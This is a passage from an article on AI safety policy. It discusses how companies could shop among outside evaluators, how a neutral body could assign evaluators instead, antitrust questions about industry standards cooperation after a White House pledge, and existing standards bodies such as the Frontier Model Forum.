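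Under the outside-test rule, a company could keep trying evaluators until one approves its model. If each of three evaluators independently had a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, a company that could try all three would have a 49% chance of getting it approved (1 − 0.8³). A neutral body could prevent this by assigning the evaluator, paying it from a common fund, and publishing every result. An independent evaluator may still run a poor test. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes a related point in its title. An evaluator who works in the company's office and on its computers may still not find out whether the model is safe.

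### Standards work since the White House Accord

By early December, the signatories of the White House Accord did not appear to have published any of the standards they had promised. Some of their companies may already have been working together. According to Levine's summary, the subscribers' complaint alleges that company representatives had met regularly since July and that OpenAI's policy chief confirmed on September 15 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been cooperating for several weeks. The complaint also says that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-wide standards body two months before Amodei's essay.

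The lawsuit makes this work more delicate. Signing a pledge at the White House doesn't exempt later private agreements from antitrust law, so the signatories would be safer meeting inside a recognized standards organization with open procedures and published minutes.

Existing bodies have mostly produced guidance. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has published technical reports on testing models and applying safeguards. Google donated a map of security risks to the Coalition for Secure AI. The evaluators' standard, AEF-1, is closer to what a rule requiring outside tests would need, but it covers how evaluators work and doesn't set the result a model must achieve before a company may use it. Formal European standards, which could carry more legal weight, are still to come.
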